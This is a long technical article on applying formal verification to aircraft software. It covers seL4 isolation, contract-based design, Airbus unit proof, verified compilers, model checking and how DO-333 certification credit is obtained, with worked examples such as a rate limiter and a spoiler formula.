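The first step relies heavily on the kernel. Klein and colleagues say the monitor program that manages each virtual machine does not have to be trusted to enforce isolation. In July 2026, however, the seL4 developers fixed a fault on Intel processors that broke isolation by letting a malicious monitor and its guest together run any code inside the kernel. The fault was in the unproved code for VT-x, the hardware feature the Little Bird used, but it affected only seL4 versions released years after the Little Bird's flights.

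The last step isn't fully proved either. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their proofs and the security analysis of the whole system was informal. And they had proved the generated communication code for only one kind of connection.

### Combining components with contracts

Once components are isolated, engineers can reason about them one at a time, but they still have to show that the parts together do what the aircraft needs. They can do this with assume-guarantee contracts, which the HACMS researchers used on the Little Bird's mission software. *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025) gives a small example. One component assumes an input below 10 and guarantees an output below 18. Another assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below 38. The first can feed the second, because any number below 18 is also below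 20, but the second can't feed the first, because it might output 30, which is above the first's limit.

Here is an invented example for an aircraft. A rectangular fence runs 10 km from west to east and 6 km from south to north. The argument has three premises:

- The checker passes on a waypoint only if its east coordinate is between 0 and 10 and its north coordinate is between 0 and 6.
- The controller receives waypoints only from the checker.
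- The controller holds the aircraft within 0.2 km of the straight line between one waypoint and the next.

Any point P on the line between two accepted waypoints, A and B, has the form (1 − t)A + tB, where t is between 0 and 1. The east coordinate of P is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 10, so it is also between 0 and 10. Its north coordinate is likewise between 0 and 6, so the whole line is inside the fence. The aircraft is within 0.2 km of some point on that line, so it is never more than 0.2 km outside the fence.

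If the aircraft must not cross the fence at all, the checker must accept only waypoints at least 0.2 km inside it. The aircraft's starting point must also pass the check, because the first leg begins there. For some fence shapes, the checker must also test the lines between waypoints. For example, if the fence excludes the corner east of 5 km and north of 3 km, the points (4, 5.5) and (9, 2) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (6.5, 3.75), is in the excluded corner.

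The premise about the checker concerns only software, and engineers can prove it from a few lines of code. The premise that no waypoint bypasses the checker depends on the kernel and its configuration.

Staying within the 0.2 km limit depends on the wind and the airframe as well as the software. An aircraft flying at 30 metres per second and banked at 25 degrees has a turning radius of about 197 metres. If it starts a right-angled turn when it reaches a waypoint, it swings that far wide of the next leg in still air, just within the limit. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it swings about 310 metres wide with the same code, which breaks the guarantee. The controller's contract must therefore include assumptions about wind, speed and how fast the aircraft can turn. The proof takes these assumptions as given, so only flight tests and weather data can show that they are realistic.

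### Where the method weakens

Klein and colleagues limit their claims to properties that the architecture can enforce, perhaps with the help of a few small components. They expect diminishing returns when a property depends on too many trusted components or on very large ones. Engineers then have to verify large programs after all, including how they interact when running concurrently.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* gives examples from popular drone autopilots. One opens the parachute on command while the drone is climbing, although its documentation forbids this. Another has about 200 settings that a ground station can change in flight. When two of its pitch settings were high, a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second caused a crash, yet the software accepts limits of up to 1,800 degrees per second. As with the false camera data on the Little Bird, isolation can't prevent these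 failures, because the harmful commands arrive through a legitimate channel.

The researchers added a run-time monitor that checks each command against extra rules, and used seL4 to stop a compromised network program from bypassing it. They built the system for simulators. The monitor can block only the dangerous combinations that someone has thought to write down.

Klein and colleagues also expect difficulties if the architecture changes while the system is running. If an aircraft could move any of five functions between two computers after a failure, there would be 32 possible arrangements, each with its own communication channels. Engineers would have to analyse all of them and the changeovers between them.

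In 2018, Klein and colleagues called for a library of proved components, which would make it practical to trust more code. Some parts existed by 2026. At that year's seL4 summit, Michal Podhradsky of Galois reported verifying an existing C Ethernet driver for a deployed system. The team had to reconstruct a model of the device from its data sheet, so the proof's accuracy depends on that model's accuracy.

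### Later projects: CASE and RapidEdge

DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme (CASE) automated much of what the HACMS teams had done by hand. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates its tools on an uncrewed surveillance aircraft whose old route planner runs on Linux. Analysis tools identified the planner and the ground station as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new security requirements. Engineers then chose standard changes from a library, such as adding a filter or moving a program into a virtual machine, and the tools applied them to the design.

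One of the added components checks the planner's routes against areas the aircraft must avoid or stay within, much like the checker in the fence example. As in HACMS, a model checker tests the components' contracts against the requirements for the whole system. Another tool generates code for filters and monitors from their contracts and proves that the resulting machine code matches those contracts. This is much stronger evidence than the memory safety that Ivory was meant to provide on the Little Bird. However, the generated programs sometimes pause to reclaim memory, which could be a problem where timing is strict.

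Cofer and colleagues call the kernel in this example "fully verified", but the seL4 list shows only a proof of functional correctness for its board, an ODROID-XU4, and no proofs of integrity or confidentiality.

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, then used the tools on the avionics of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. They added a gateway so that soldiers' and pilots' tablets could connect wirelessly without exposing the existing network. The project finished on time and within budget, but it took place in a laboratory rather than in flight. The engineers wrote some of the networking code by hand because it was too complicated for the tools to generate, and nobody had updated the seL4 proofs to cover the gateway's hardware.

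Collins has since moved RapidEdge, its mission software for teams of small uncrewed aircraft, onto seL4. The work is part of PROVERS, a DARPA programme that aims to let ordinary product engineers maintain proofs. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, Cofer (2025) reports that unmodified RapidEdge software ran in a Linux virtual machine and completed a surveillance mission with several simulated aircraft, using a real development board as the mission computer.

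This is the first of the four retrofit steps. It restricts the software's contact with the outside world to one interface, but nothing yet isolates the parts of RapidEdge from each other. RapidEdge also needs several cores, so the single-core limit forced the team to run two of its applications on the simulator. Collins plans to add a firewall, a message guard and a behaviour monitor, and to move to several cores when seL4 supports them.

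### How this differs from partitioned computers on airliners

Airliners already run programs of different importance on shared computers. The avionics standard ARINC 653 describes how an operating system can give each partition its own memory and slots in a repeating schedule. Such fixed schedules have been common in avionics for decades, and CASE used one too. DornerWorks' *The Open Source, Formally-Proven seL4 Microkernel* explains that the operating system must meet the certification level of its most critical partition, so if a level A function shares a computer with a level D function, the operating system needs level A evidence.

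seL4 therefore didn't introduce the idea of partitioning to aviation. It offers a different kind of evidence. Developers of certified systems usually support their claims of isolation with reviews, analysis and tests, while the seL4 proofs cover every request that a program could make, including hostile ones. This matters most for security. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial families of small-kernel operating systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

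The certified systems have the advantage that regulators have already accepted them in airliners. Heiser lists one seL4-based civil aviation product, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, but doesn't say what approval it has. CASE left it to other research programmes to use its evidence to show conformity with standards such as DO-178C. A manufacturer that replaced a certified partitioning system with seL4 would have stronger evidence of isolation on a supported single-core processor, but would still have to satisfy the regulator at the level required for the system's most critical function.

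## Proving the code: what makers of certified aircraft have done

Airbus has used proofs as part of the evidence for certifying its airliners since the A380. Each proof is much smaller in scale than seL4's, covering a single C function, typically ten to a hundred lines long, and showing that it meets its low-level requirement. Dassault and Rockwell Collins have published results from other uses of formal verification, on flight control software and cockpit displays.

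### Unit proof at Airbus

*Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that Airbus replaced unit testing with unit proof for one critical A380 application. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and others, 2013) reports that unit proof also replaced some testing on the A350 and the A400M, a military transport. Ledinot works for Dassault and another co-author of the second paper is an Airbus engineer, so these are largely the companies' own accounts.

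A unit test runs one function on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas et al., 2018) describes Airbus's older process, in which engineers worked out those values by hand from informal requirements and colleagues then reviewed the tests. Verification as a whole had grown to about 70% of development costs.

In unit proof, the designer writes a function's requirement in logic as a contract, with a precondition (what the function assumes) and a postcondition (what it guarantees). After a programmer writes the function, a tool works backwards through the code from the postcondition to find what must be true before the function runs for the postcondition to hold. A theorem prover then tries to show that this condition follows from the precondition.

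Airbus used these proofs instead of unit tests for both normal and abnormal inputs, except for run-time errors such as overflow. The proofs apply to C source code, so engineers also had to examine the compiler's output to make sure the proved properties still held. The high-level requirements were still in ordinary language, and Airbus kept testing the assembled program against them. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the additional checks, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They don't give the size of the proved code or the amount of effort saved.

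### Example: proving a rate limiter

Control software often limits how fast a command can change, so that a sudden demand doesn't jerk a control surface. Suppose a function runs 50 times a second and may change its output by at most 2 units each time:

new = old + clamp(cmd − old, −2, 2)

Here cmd is the commanded value and old is the previous output. The clamp leaves a number between −2 and 2 alone and replaces any other number with the nearer limit. If old is 100 and cmd is 110, the difference is 10, the clamp reduces it to 2, and the new output is 102.

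Now suppose the program stores the difference in 16 bits, which can hold −32,768 to 32,767. If cmd is 32,767 and old is −1, the difference is 32,768. This is one above the maximum, so it wraps round, like the sum of the two altimeter readings, and becomes −32,768. The clamp turns this into −2, and the output moves to −3 instead of 1. If the command doesn't change and the output is also a 16-bit number, the output keeps falling for about five and a half minutes until it reaches −32,767, then jumps to 32,767 in a single step.

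Limiting both inputs to between −16,383 and 16,383 removes the fault. The difference then lies between −32,766 and 32,766, which fits. A limit of 16,384 would be too generous, because 16,384 − (−16,384) is 32,768 again. The function's contract could therefore read:

- **Precondition:** cmd and old are both between −16,383 and 16,383.
- **Postcondition:** if cmd is more than 2 above old, new is old + 2. If cmd is more than 2 below old, new is old − 2. Otherwise new equals cmd. In every case, new is between −16,383 and 16,383.

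The prover first has to check that cmd − old fits in 16 bits, which follows from the precondition. It then has to check three cases. If cmd is more than 2 above old, the clamp returns 2, so new is old + 2, which is still below cmd. If cmd is more than 2 below old, the clamp returns −2, so new is old − 2, which is still above cmd. Otherwise the clamp changes nothing, and new is old + (cmd − old), which is cmd. In all three cases new is either between old and cmd or equal to cmd, so it stays within the limits. Since new becomes old on the next cycle, the precondition will hold on every cycle as long as the starting value and every command are within the limits.

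A weaker contract might require only that the output never change by more than 2. The faulty step from −1 to −3 would satisfy that contract, and so would a function whose output never changes. Airbus engineers therefore review each contract by hand to confirm that it specifies the value of every output under every condition.

The proof also assumes that no other part of the program passes in a command of 20,000. In the process that Brahmi and colleagues described in 2018, the unit prover assumes more broadly that arithmetic never overflows, so it would accept the rate limiter even without the input limits. Airbus uses a separate tool, Astrée, to check for overflow.

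### Checking whole programs for errors, timing and memory use

Astrée uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors across a complete program. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reported that it could analyse 500,000 lines of code quickly enough for an industrial project. It raises almost no false alarms, but only on the kind of program its developers specialised it for, which is control software generated from diagrams. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas) says that even a small number of false alarms must be reduced to zero, because an engineer must investigate every alarm and a real error could be among them.

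Two other tools work on the machine code. The first, aiT, uses a model of the processor and its memory to calculate an upper limit on how long each task can take. If the limit for a task is 8 milliseconds and the schedule allows it 10, the task will always finish in time, provided the model is right. If the limit is 11, the task may still be fast enough, because the tool overestimates. The second, StackAnalyzer, calculates an upper limit on the size of each task's stack, the memory it uses for temporary data. Airbus fixes the size of each stack when it builds the program, and a task that needs more will fail in flight.

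| Tool | What it establishes | Programs and reported size | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat, later Frama-C | A function meets its contract | Parts of critical software on the A380, A400M and A350, size not reported; over 3,000 functions in three later products | Unit tests |
| Astrée | No overflow, division by zero or invalid memory access | Whole control programs; 500,000 lines | Part of the source code review |
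| aiT | Longest time a task can take | Critical real-time programs; size not reported | Manual analysis |
| StackAnalyzer | Most stack memory a task can need | Many Airbus products; size not reported | Manual analysis |
| Fluctuat | Largest rounding error in a calculation | Libraries and short chains of calculations | Manual analysis |

Unit proof was the only one of Airbus's analyses that replaced a test. Moy and Ledinot say Airbus doesn't regard the others as alternatives to testing. In 2018, Airbus was claiming certification credit for the timing and stack results (credit means that a regulator accepts the evidence as meeting an objective). Brahmi and colleagues say Airbus used Astrée "prior to certification", and they don't list Astrée among the tools that earned credit.

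Airbus also has a practical reason to keep testing. Souyris and colleagues point out that manufacturers often develop a new flight control computer and its software together, so running the software on the real computer also exposes hardware faults, which a proof about C code can't do.

### Proof as the normal method at Airbus

For its first decade or so, unit proof had a limited effect on Airbus's costs. Brahmi and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of preparing inputs for the proof tools. Airbus responded by redesigning its whole process around contracts. Designers now write each contract once, in a purpose-built language, and a compiler turns it into inputs for either proof or testing. If a function is too difficult to prove, engineers can test it without rewriting the contract.

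Airbus also replaced Caveat, by then obsolete, with Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C code. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes how Airbus and the French research centre that makes Frama-C raised the share of proofs that Frama-C completes automatically.

The best figures come from *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, a 2020 set of slides by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues. About 60 developers, each with 12 days of training, had used the process on three new products. They had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5% of them, leaving about 50 to test. They also had to test 230 routines in assembly language, which the prover can't handle, so proofs covered about 92% of all routines. For 336 functions, someone had to write a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. In 75 cases, someone had to finish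 part of the proof by hand.

These figures show that ordinary avionics developers can prove thousands of functions. By 2020 the process was mandatory for all new avionics software that Airbus developed in-house. But the slides were an interim report, written before the first products were complete. The certification authority had accepted the plans for developing and verifying the software, a step that comes before approving the finished software.

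The slides also mention that developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract. A developer who derives the contract from finished code is likely to copy any mistakes into it, and the proof will then succeed despite them.

Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues said the process had not reached that target. They had no definite measurements yet, but they were very confident of a 50% productivity gain on the first two projects.

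### A verified compiler for the ATR 42 and 72

A proof about source code is only useful in flight if the compiler translates the code faithfully. Airbus's flight control team used to compile without optimisation, which made the software slower but kept the machine code in the same structure as the source, so that engineers could compare the two.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. *The structure of CompCert*, published by AbsInt, the German company that sells the compiler, puts the proof at 100,000 lines and six person-years, roughly half of what seL4's first proof took. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011) evaluated CompCert for level A software at Airbus. It appealed because engineers could turn on optimisation and rely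 on the proof instead of the resemblance between source and machine code. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a 12% improvement in the worst-case execution time of some Airbus software.

It took another 15 years for a compiler to earn certification credit on an aircraft. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that its compiler had been qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional turboprop airliners. To qualify it, AbsInt and its customer had to produce enough evidence about the compiler for its output to count towards a certification objective. The project says this is the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software by using a compiler. It describes the qualification, done with guidance from Airbus, as "a huge effort".

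AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that, with this credit, a proof about the source code can now replace some of the tests that would otherwise show that the machine code meets its low-level requirements. This removes much of the additional work that unit proof used to involve. A verified compiler doesn't correct errors in the source code, so it will translate the faulty rate limiter exactly as written. CompCert's proof also doesn't cover the ordinary assembler and linker that process its output, and AbsInt supplies a separate tool to check the finished file.

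### Robustness proofs at Dassault

Dassault has applied formal verification to the flight control software of its Falcon business jets since 2004, though Moy and Ledinot describe this work as experimental. A tool generates the C code from diagrams, and the pieces that Dassault analyses average about 50,000 lines.

The aim is to show robustness, meaning that the software keeps working correctly when its inputs are abnormal. The diagrams contain a few hundred assertions about values inside the program, most of which give a range, such as the values that a library function can accept. Tests that try to violate these assertions from outside the program are expensive to design and inconclusive. Dassault's control engineers therefore used to argue by hand that no input, normal or abnormal, could violate any of them. Together with checks on the design rules, this took about a person-month per release.

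Frama-C now does most of this. Engineers give it input ranges wide enough to allow for abnormal values, and it calculates the range of every value that depends on those inputs. This proves about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers deal with the rest. An expert needs about a person-month to set up the analysis, most of it spent finding extra assertions about numerical library functions, so there is no saving on the first release. After that, the engineers who check the models can rerun it themselves, and each release takes about a person-month less. The saving lasts until someone makes a substantial change to the algorithms.

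Moy and Ledinot present Dassault's work as a replacement for robustness testing, but they also say the company had never done this check by testing. Dassault therefore saved a person-month of manual analysis, which is weak evidence of how much testing a proof could save.

### Model checking at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins, which later led the HACMS team, concentrated on finding mistakes in designs before they became code. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes tools that translate the diagrams engineers already draw into the input languages of model checkers and theorem provers, so engineers don't have to build a second model just for the proof.

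In an early study, *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003) verified several hundred properties of a model of a flight guidance system's mode logic and found several errors in the process. This logic decides, for example, whether the aircraft is holding an altitude or following a course. The paper's title refers to requirements, which conventionally take the form "the system shall".

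The ADGS-2100 was a much larger application. It runs the cockpit displays of large commercial aircraft, and its software decides what appears on which screen. Cofer, Whalen and Miller report that the team wrote the requirements as 593 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end of the project, the product's own engineers were running the checks after every change.

Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) gives state counts for another project's software, which managed redundant equipment on a Lockheed Martin uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force's research laboratory sponsored the project.

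| Part of the model | Reachable states | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Voter, which compares three redundant signals | 60 trillion | 48 |
| Reset manager | 132 billion | 8 |
| Failure processing | 21,000 | 6 |

The voter's diagram had only 96 blocks and three state charts, but it had so many states that a program checking a million a second would need almost two years to visit them all. The model checker, NuSMV, avoids visiting states one at a time by using formulas that each describe a huge set of them.

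One team tested the software while another used model checking. In the first phase, the model checking team found 12 errors with 40% of the total effort, and the testing team found none with the other 60%. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods on aircraft software. But it was a single trial, reported by the company that developed the tools, and the software was the kind of switching logic that suits model checking best.

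None of these results shows that Rockwell Collins dropped a required test. The company reports that the benefit was fewer design mistakes and therefore less expensive testing later. Other manufacturers may do similar work without publishing it. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, a paper version of the company's retrospective, says that developers of critical systems routinely use proprietary formal tools.

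### Why small sequential functions are the easiest to prove

An avionics function like the rate limiter has few inputs, stores one number and runs from start to finish without interruption. At levels A to C, DO-178C already requires developers to write a low-level requirement for it, so turning that requirement into a contract takes only a little more work.

Unit proof can miss errors in how functions call each other, because the tool replaces each called function with a stand-in. If the caller passes degrees to a function that expects tenths of a degree, both functions can satisfy their own contracts and the program will still be wrong. In 2009, Airbus was researching proofs for groups of functions to catch such errors. Souyris and colleagues wrote at the time that nobody had a cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program in C met its functional requirements.

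Floating-point numbers, which most control laws use, complicate even a simple contract. Single-precision numbers hold about seven significant digits. Suppose a floating-point version of the rate limiter has an old output of 1 and a command of 0.0000000001. The difference should be −0.9999999999, but the computer rounds it to −1, so the new output is 0. The error is harmless, but it violates the postcondition, which requires new to equal cmd. The contract needs a tolerance, and the proof has to track rounding through every operation. Airbus uses Fluctuat on library functions and short chains of calculations to show that the errors are small enough for the prover to treat the numbers as exact. A full control law feeds its results back into itself for hours, so someone has to show that the errors don't build up.

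The rate limiter's proof implicitly assumes that old keeps its value while the function runs, and concurrency can break that assumption. Suppose old is 0 and cmd is 10, and another task resets old to 100 just after the subtraction. The function adds 2 and returns 102, when it should have moved down towards the command and returned 98. A proof has to cover 184,756 ways of interleaving two tasks of ten steps each, and about 5.6 trillion for three such tasks. For its most critical programs, Airbus avoids the problem by fixing the order of the tasks in advance on a single processor. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) extended the search for run-time errors to concurrent avionics software, and Brahmi and colleagues considered that work mature by 2018. Showing that such software has no run-time errors is still much easier than showing that it does the right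 thing.

Large amounts of stored data are a problem even for a theorem prover, which doesn't have to search every state. Someone has to tell the prover how the stored values relate to each other, and this gets harder as programs build more complex data structures. In 2020, Airbus gave a linked list, a chain of records in which each one points to the next, as its example of C code that its engineers had to test instead of proving.

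## Getting a regulator to accept a proof

Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities before it could replace unit tests with proofs on the A380. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the guidance then in force, mentioned formal methods briefly as an alternative method and left the applicant to make the whole case. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, says that this was apparently "not a trivial matter" for Airbus and quotes a DO-178B user who complained, "There is no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project."

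DO-333 came out of such complaints. The committee that revised DO-178B first met in March 2005 and set up a subgroup on formal methods, in which staff from the FAA and EASA worked with engineers from Airbus, Dassault, Rockwell Collins and NASA. The committee approved the supplement in 2010, and RTCA issued it with DO-178C in 2011. Manufacturers have been slow to use it, even though regulators wrote it with the companies that had the most experience of proof.

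Applicants have to follow DO-333 only if they want a formal analysis to count as evidence. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 account of the draft supplement by Brown, Delseny and other members of the subgroup, explains that a team can write its requirements in a formal notation, verify them in the usual way and ignore the supplement. A team can also use formal analysis to claim credit for a single objective and meet the rest by review and testing.

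### From the plan to the proof

The applicant starts by agreeing on a plan with the authority. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a company that sells compilers and proof tools, advises applicants to submit the plan early and justify each formal method in it, using details from the tool's makers about the underlying mathematics. If a team skips unit tests and then fails to convince the authority, it will have to write them.

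The applicant must then show that the notation is unambiguous, with a mathematically defined meaning for everything that engineers can write in it. Suppose a requirement reads, "When armed, the ground spoilers shall deploy once the aircraft has landed." Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown to destroy lift. "Has landed" could mean several things, so the designers write a formula instead:

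deploy = armed and (loaded or spinning)

"Loaded" means that the wheels are carrying weight, and "spinning" means that they are turning. The formula is unambiguous, but it may not express the intended requirement. Wheels keep spinning for a while after take-off, so if the spoilers are armed then, they will rise just as the aircraft leaves the ground. A prover would accept code that does this, because the code matches the formula. DO-333 therefore requires a review or analysis of whether each formal statement faithfully represents the original requirement, and Brown and colleagues warn that this is difficult if the two are very different.

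A formal model may leave out details as long as it is conservative, meaning that anything true of the model is also true of the real system. Joyce gives the example of a system in which input x or y can turn electrical power on and input z turns it off. If engineers leave out y to keep the model small, and the model keeps the power off after z until x arrives, they can prove that the wires are dead when they may be live. A conservative model would let the power come on at any moment after z. Engineers could prove less with it, but anything they proved would also be true of the real system.

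The analysis method must also be sound, which means that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Many useful tools aren't sound. A model checker that follows only the first 100 steps of a program may find plenty of faults, but it can't rule out one at step 101. An analyser that treats floating-point numbers as exact could report that the rate limiter always reaches its command when rounding can prevent it from doing so. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) says that a verification method for critical software must be automatic and sound, including for floating-point arithmetic.

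Even a sound method can prove false statements if engineers add a false axiom to it. For example, the rule that any number times its reciprocal is 1 is false for zero. If an engineer adds this rule to a prover that gives zero a reciprocal, the prover can derive 0 = 1, and from that any statement. Joyce thought it unclear what an applicant should give the authority as objective evidence of soundness.

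Next, the applicant has to describe and justify every assumption. The proof of the rate limiter assumed that both inputs stay between −16,383 and 16,383. Engineers could justify this by proving that every function that calls the limiter respects those limits. Assumptions about the world need other evidence. To prove that the spoilers never deploy in flight, engineers would have to assume that the wheels are never loaded in flight, and never spin in flight while the spoilers are armed. They might justify the second part with brakes that stop the wheels after take-off and an interlock that prevents arming until they have stopped. Someone would have to test that the brakes and the interlock do this on the aircraft.

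The applicant then matches each piece of analysis to an objective. AdaCore considers almost all the verification objectives candidates for this. The table gives examples based mainly on Brown and colleagues' account.

| Objective | What a formal analysis can contribute | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are accurate and consistent | A precise notation and a search for contradictions | Review whether the formal version keeps the original meaning |
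| Requirements are traceable to the level above | Proof that they satisfy the higher level and that each is needed | Review requirements that the designers added themselves |
| Source code complies with low-level requirements | Proof that each function meets its contract | Justify the assumptions |
| Partitions stay separate | Proof of isolation | Check the configuration and the hardware |
| Executable code complies and copes with abnormal inputs | Proof about the source code | Show that the proof still holds after compilation, and test on the target |

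*Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) does this for SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Moy, who manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, counts three objectives for low-level requirements, six for source code, two for executable code and four that replace structural coverage. These 15 are a substantial part of the verification work but a minority of the 71 objectives at level A.

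### Showing that a proof survives compilation

A proof about source code counts towards the objectives for executable code only if the compiler preserves the proved properties. Brown and colleagues compare this with existing practice, in which engineers measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the source code and treat the result as evidence about the executable code.

The most direct solution is to trust the compiler, but Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that companies rarely qualify compilers because of the effort. The usual alternative is to restrict the source language and compiler options so that engineers can trace each part of the machine code back to the source, as Airbus did. Analyses that run on the machine code, such as those for timing and stack use, avoid the problem.

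Moy proposes a less laborious method for SPARK, whose contracts can also run as checks inside the program. The team runs its integration tests with the contracts switched on. If the compiler has mistranslated a function, it will probably violate its contract during a test. The team then runs the same tests with the contracts switched off and confirms that the outputs match, which shows that compiling the contracts didn't change the rest of the program.

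This is practical, but it makes the argument depend on testing again. Suppose the compiler mistranslates an addition only when the result is 32,767. The proof rules out errors at every value in the source code, but the integration tests will reveal the compiler's error only if one of them produces that number. Moy relied on "very high probability" and saw no reasonable way to be confident that a compiler preserves meaning in all cases. The qualification of CompCert for the ATR 42 and 72 in 2026 provides such a way, at least for C.

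### What structural coverage is for

Conventional projects test executable code against its requirements. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) gives this testing two purposes: to show that the software does what its requirements specify, and to show with high confidence that no errors remain that could cause an unacceptable failure. Finite tests can't guarantee the second, so DO-178C also requires engineers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise.

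If some code never ran during testing, engineers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement. The code may be dead, which means it is there by mistake and can never run, or deactivated, which means it is there on purpose but not for use on this aircraft. Measuring coverage can therefore reveal unintended functions as well as weak tests.

At level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. For the spoiler formula, four tests are enough:

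| Test | Armed | Loaded | Spinning | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 show the same effect for loaded wheels, and tests 3 and 4 show it for spinning wheels. Level B requires only that the decision come out both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough there. A decision with 20 conditions has 1,048,576 combinations, but 21 well-chosen tests can satisfy MC/DC.

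Using fewer tests can let errors through. Suppose a programmer misreads "or" and writes code that deploys the spoilers if exactly one of the two wheel signals is true. All four tests still pass, and they still achieve full MC/DC. But on a normal landing the wheels are both loaded and spinning, so the spoilers stay down. A competent tester would surely try a normal landing, though the coverage criterion doesn't require it. A prover has to check all eight combinations, so the proof would fail.

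### What replaces coverage when engineers use proof

Coverage measures such as MC/DC are meaningless for a proof, because nobody runs the code. The subgroup looked at what structural coverage was meant to find and chose four activities that together serve the same purpose:

- **Cover each requirement completely.** A proof considers every input, but only under its assumptions, so the applicant has to verify those too.
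- **Check that the requirements are complete.** They must specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. Suppose the designers had written only that armed spoilers deploy when the wheels are loaded and that unarmed spoilers stay down. Nothing would specify what happens when the spoilers are armed and the wheels are not loaded. A tool can find that gap, but it can't notice that everyone forgot about broken wheel sensors.
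- **Look for unintended data flow.** Suppose the spoiler function also contains a stray line that changes the brake pressure. It could still meet its contract for the spoilers. Engineers find the line by comparing what the code reads and writes with what the design allows.
- **Look for dead and deactivated code.** DO-333 requires engineers to do this by review or by an analysis that isn't formal.

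Moy and Ledinot explain the last rule by noting that no practical tool can find all the code that can never run without also raising too many false alarms to be useful. Airbus instead has an independent reviewer read the source code to look for it. Review is weaker than testing here, because coverage tools automatically list code that the tests never reached. But code that can't run does no harm unless a hardware fault or a later change makes it reachable, and the other activities should expose unwanted code that can run.

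Applicants who can't show that their requirements are complete have to go back to structural coverage. Joyce warned that they might then need almost as much testing as without formal methods. He was also unsure whether current tools offered a practical way to find unintended functions, since people rarely used formal methods for that.

The rules also restrict how engineers can combine proof and testing. The subgroup concluded that engineers could establish coverage for a software component by either method, but not by a mixture. Suppose a function has 40 paths and the prover can't handle two of them. The engineers can't test those two and count the proof for the other 38, so they have to divide the function or test all of it. Airbus's practice of proving most functions and testing the few it can't prove seems compatible with this rule if a single function can count as a component. The subgroup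 left open the possibility that researchers would find a sound way to combine partial proofs with partial tests.

### Which tests remain

Every submission needs some testing. In 2010, Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying executable code. But AdaCore says that under the published supplement, formal analysis may satisfy every objective for executable code except compatibility with the target computer, which requires integration tests of the software and hardware.

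Those tests check what can't be determined from the source code. A proof about the spoiler function treats "loaded" as a value in memory, so it can't show that the sensor is wired to the right pin, that the driver reads the right address or that the signal arrives in time. Some of the driver faults on the HACMS quadcopter were of this kind.

Unit proof therefore mainly replaces tests of individual functions, so a manufacturer still needs test rigs, target hardware and the people who run them.

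### NASA's case studies on a flight guidance system

DO-333 specifies what applicants have to show but leaves much of the method to them. NASA expected companies to need more guidance, and in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce some. The main result, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, was a report by Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins with three worked examples.

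All three use the same dual-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's state with the heading or altitude the pilot has selected and works out how to steer. One uses theorem proving, another model checking and the third abstract interpretation. Each focuses on the evidence its method produces and how an applicant could use it to meet the verification objectives in DO-178C.

A shared example is useful because a real guidance system needs more than one method. Model checking suits the system's mode logic and can show that the design complies with its requirements. Abstract interpretation suits the steering calculations, where ruling out run-time errors is part of showing that the source code is accurate. Neither result can replace the other, so an applicant who wanted credit for both would have to justify two methods and two sets of assumptions, and trust at least two tools.

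NASA describes the examples as realistic but not as a complete certification effort. They show what a submission could look like, but not that an authority would accept it.

### Qualifying a prover, or just its checker

A tool usually needs qualification if a project relies on its output without checking it. DO-330 provides the guidance for this. AdaCore stresses that qualification applies only to a particular project and a particular claim for credit. A vendor can supply most of the evidence and call its tool "qualifiable", but each applicant has to complete the work. Qualifying a tool on one project makes it much more likely that the next project can qualify it too.

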